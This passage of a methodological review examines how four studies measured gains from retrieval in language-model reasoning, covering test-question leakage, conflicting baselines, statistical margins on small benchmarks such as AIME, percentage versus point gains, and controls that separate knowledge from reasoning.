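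Wu and colleagues had less control over their datastore. They relied on Nvidia to remove test questions from the Nemotron collection, and they concede that some risk of a leak remains. The dates don't rule one out, because DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the stored solutions, came out in January 2025, a few weeks before that year's AIME, and could have written some of them after the exam.

Agents that search many times have a higher risk of leakage than systems that search once, because every query is another chance to find the leaked answer. Poudel and colleagues list leakage as an open concern for BrowseComp.

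None of these precautions removes the effect of test questions that appeared in the model's training text. A model that saw a question in training may answer it correctly even without retrieval, which leaves retrieval less to improve. Leaks into the training text can therefore hide the gain from retrieval, whereas leaks into the datastore exaggerate it.

### One model, two baselines

Li and colleagues reported that QwQ-32B-Preview solved 83.2% of MATH-500 without search and 86.4% with Search-o1. Lyu and colleagues later measured 91.0% without search for what appears to be the same model, 4.6 points above Search-o1's best result.

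The two groups used the same sampling settings and output limit, and both got 58.1% on GPQA-Diamond. But Lyu and colleagues used different prompts, which may explain the gap on MATH-500. Part of the gap could also come from a different way of reading the final answers, since the same mathematical answer can take several forms.

The two closed-book runs differ by 39 problems, while Search-o1 gained 16, so the setup mattered more than twice as much as the search. The search may still have helped, because Li and colleagues compared their own runs with each other. Retrieval also added a similar amount to the higher baseline, where Lyu and colleagues gained 11 problems with CompactDS and 15 with Google. But the higher baseline suggests that the model didn't need search to reach 86.4%. Running Search-o1 with the other prompt would show whether it adds another three points to the 91.0% or mostly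 fixes mistakes that the better setup already avoids.

The measured gains are also in doubt because a search run that gives no answer falls back to the closed-book answer, while closed-book runs have no second answer to use. For example, with invented numbers, if ten of 500 search runs never finish and the closed-book model solved six of those problems, the fallback adds 1.2 points to the retrieval score.

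Baselines agree more closely in other cases. Arabzadeh and colleagues measured 45.9% on MATH for Llama 3.1 8B, and Lyu and colleagues measured 46.9%. For Qwen2.5-32B, Arabzadeh and colleagues measured 73.6%, and Li and colleagues measured 75.8%. Differences of this size are unremarkable because the groups may have used different samples of problems, but the eight-point gap for QwQ stands out.

A baseline can also be weak because it gets less computation. Wu and colleagues handled this better than the others by giving their baseline the same number of attempts and keeping the shortest ones. Their appendix also includes a comparison with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer from 30 attempts.

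| Model | Benchmark | Shortest attempts | Majority vote | Reasoning Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | AIME 2024 | 64.7 | 57.3 | 75.8 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 50.2 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 57.5 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 44.7 | 47.2 | 46.1 |

On AIME, retrieving procedures beat both baselines. On GPQA-Diamond, the vote, which uses no datastore, came within two questions of Reasoning Memory for one model and beat it for the other. The gain on science questions is therefore much less certain than the gain on mathematics.

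### How much could be chance?

In the test by Arabzadeh and colleagues, GPT-5's score on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 rose from 86.7% to 93.3%, or from 52 correct answers to 56.

A score on 60 problems is a sample, and another 60 of the same difficulty would give a somewhat different score. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores as fractions and *n* is the number of problems, the standard error of the difference, a measure of its typical random variation, is roughly

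$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 5.4 points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of the measured gain, so the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point loss to a 17-point gain. The table applies the same formula to other gains.

| Test | Problems | Gain in points | Extra right answers | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
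| Llama 3.1 8B with CompactDS, MMLU-Pro | 1,400 | 13.3 | 186 | ±3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with CompactDS, MATH | 700 | 9.0 | 63 | ±5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with CompactDS, GPQA | 448 | 2.5 | 11 | ±6.1 |
| QwQ-32B with CompactDS, MATH-500 | 500 | 2.2 | 11 | ±3.3 |
| QwQ-32B with CompactDS, GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 5.0 | 10 | ±9.6 |
| GPT-5 with thinking traces, AIME | 60 | 6.7 | 4 | ±10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking traces, AIME | 60 | 30.0 | 18 | ±15.8 |

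Three of the seven gains are larger than their margins.

The formula treats the two scores as if they came from different problems, which wastes information because both versions of GPT-5 attempted the same 60. Problems that both solve or both miss don't help show which version is better, so a paired comparison looks only at those that one solves and the other misses. If retrieval made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favor either version.

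The best case for GPT-5 is that retrieval fixed four problems and broke none. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur 12.5% of the time (2 × ½⁴). If retrieval fixed six problems and broke two, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 29%. Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probability is below 5% in every case. Even if retrieval fixed all 28 problems that the model had missed and broke ten others, it would be about 0.5%.

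Small tests also make it hard to detect real gains. Suppose retrieval really corrects the model's answers on 10% of problems and makes correct answers wrong on 3.3%, for the same net gain of 6.7 points. A paired test would need about 230 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain, which is almost eight years of AIME problems.

Choosing the best of several results makes the measured gains less reliable. GPT-5's 93.3% is the best score among five ways of storing the traces. The average over the five is 90.3%, about two problems better than without retrieval. Arabzadeh and colleagues also compared one, three and five retrieved entries on the same AIME problems that they report. Replacing the retriever lowered GPT-5's best score to 90.0%, raised gpt-oss-120b's score with the Struct entries from 81.7% to 88.3%, and lowered Gemini's score with the Semantic entries from 83.3% to 75.0%.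 The choice of retriever can therefore change a score by four or five problems, though it has little to do with the value of the traces.

Wu and colleagues averaged eight attempts per problem, which evens out lucky guesses but removes only some of the chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and those might happen to suit the stored procedures. Of the four groups, only Wu and colleagues mark which results pass a paired significance test. Some of their wins are clearly too small to pass, such as 51.1% against 50.8% on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek's version of Llama.

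The 36 comparisons between Reasoning Memory and selection alone are not independent, because each pairing of a model and a benchmark appears twice, once at each of two budgets. But Reasoning Memory did better at both budgets in 17 of the 18 pairings, which would be very unlikely if the procedures had no effect.

Poudel and colleagues found that most studies of search agents omit the variation between repeated runs and give no confidence intervals, so they declined to combine results across papers. They do show how much one effect varies between benchmarks. Leaving retrieved text out of the training calculation, as Search-R1 does, raised the 3-billion-weight model's score by a median of 4.3 points over seven question sets, but the changes ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 10.3.

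### Percentages and points

A relative gain divides the improvement by the starting score. Llama 3.1 8B gained 13.3 points on MMLU-Pro from a closed-book score of 39.8%, which Lyu and colleagues report in their abstract as a 33% gain. The model got about another eighth of the questions right, but a reader could easily take the 33% to mean another third.

The same improvement also looks larger as a percentage when the starting score is lower. In the main trace experiments, before any change of retriever or problem collection, the best results for both GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b were four problems above their baselines. Arabzadeh and colleagues report this as 7.6% for GPT-5 and 8.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 19.5%, which is 9.8 points, and a gain of 8.9% over the baseline with equal attempts, which is 4.9 points.

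Relative gains can change which subject seems to benefit most. With 30 attempts, Reasoning Memory gained more points in mathematics (12) than in programming (9), but its relative gain was larger in programming (28.9%, compared with 19.0% in mathematics).

Another way to compare gains is to ask what share of the mistakes retrieval removed. The table shows the three measures for CompactDS.

| Benchmark | Model | Points gained | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
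|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Llama, 8B | 13.3 | 33% | 22% |
| | Llama, 70B | 7.6 | 13% | 18% |
| MATH | Llama, 8B | 9.0 | 19% | 17% |
| | Llama, 70B | 4.7 | 7% | 17% |

On MATH, the larger model gained about a third as much as the smaller one relative to its starting score and about half as much in points, but it eliminated the same share of its errors. Whether stronger models gain less from retrieval therefore depends partly on how the gain is calculated. The choice between likelihood and accuracy matters even more, since Singh and colleagues found that small models gained more in likelihood and large models gained more in accuracy.

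Relative gains are also harder to check. Lyu and colleagues report a 36% gain on the physics questions in GPQA, but their scores for that model are 26.7% closed-book and at most 33.7% with CompactDS, a relative gain of at most 26%. The 36% may be a typing error, which would have been easier to spot if the gain had been given in percentage points.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning

A gain that survives all of this may still come from facts that the model lacked. One way to find out is to supply the facts directly and measure any further gain. Wu and colleagues came closest to this with the paragraphs of facts and procedures that GPT-5.2 wrote, but their averages combine very different results across benchmarks. For the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the facts added 22.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, 4.0 on AIME 2024 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The procedures added 25.4, 2.9 and 5.9 points, respectively.

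This suggests that small models' scores on GPQA-Diamond depend heavily on knowledge, even though researchers often use the benchmark to test reasoning. Even if hints in the paragraphs explain some of the gain, a rise on GPQA seems weaker evidence of better reasoning than a rise on AIME.

Changing the names and numbers, as *MemoReason* does with documents, is a stricter control and could work for mathematics too. If the cousins problem asked for 2020 cousins instead of 4040, the answer would be 106 instead of 107. This change would distinguish a system that had learned the method from one that had retrieved the original solution and copied its answer. None of the four studies included such a test.

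When Arabzadeh and colleagues gave three models random passages on three benchmarks, the change in score ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 1.0. A gain of about a point on GPQA-Diamond or LiveCodeBench is therefore not evidence that the retrieved content helped.

Some of their other results suggest that a score can change for reasons unrelated to knowledge or reasoning. Adding passages from Stack Exchange lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on GPQA-Diamond from 70.7% to 34.3%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each lost half a point with text from the same source. A drop this large in only one model looks more like the result of cut-off answers, or answers the scoring program could not read, than of bad reasoning. If formatting can lower a score this much, it could also account for some of the smaller gains.

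The table shows which controls each study used.

| | CompactDS | Search-o1 | Reasoning Memory | Thinking traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for leaked questions | 13-word runs | None listed | Nvidia's filter, and a date limit for Google | 13-word runs |
| Test problems newer than the stored text | No | No | Only for the Google baseline | Only AIME |
| Random or empty text instead of passages | No | No | Empty | Random |
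| Baseline with equal computation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison of facts with methods | No | No | Yes | Full working against final outputs |
| Strongest model tested | Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 |

No study used all of the controls. Wu and colleagues used the best controls for computation, and Arabzadeh and colleagues used the cleanest test problems. Running Reasoning Memory on the 2026 AIME problems, or giving the trace experiments a baseline with a larger output limit, would combine some of these strengths.

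The newest model the four studies tested is GPT-5, from August 2025. None of them tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos Preview, and Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 only to write paragraphs for other models. The studies also tested no model with fewer than 7 billion weights.

AIME may no longer be able to measure the effect of retrieval on the strongest models. In a paired test, retrieval has to correct at least six wrong answers, even if it spoils no right ones, to bring the probability of a chance result below 5%. GPT-5 missed only eight of the 60 problems. A model that misses five or fewer can't reach that threshold even if retrieval corrects every mistake, so newer models will need to be tested on a longer or much harder set of problems.
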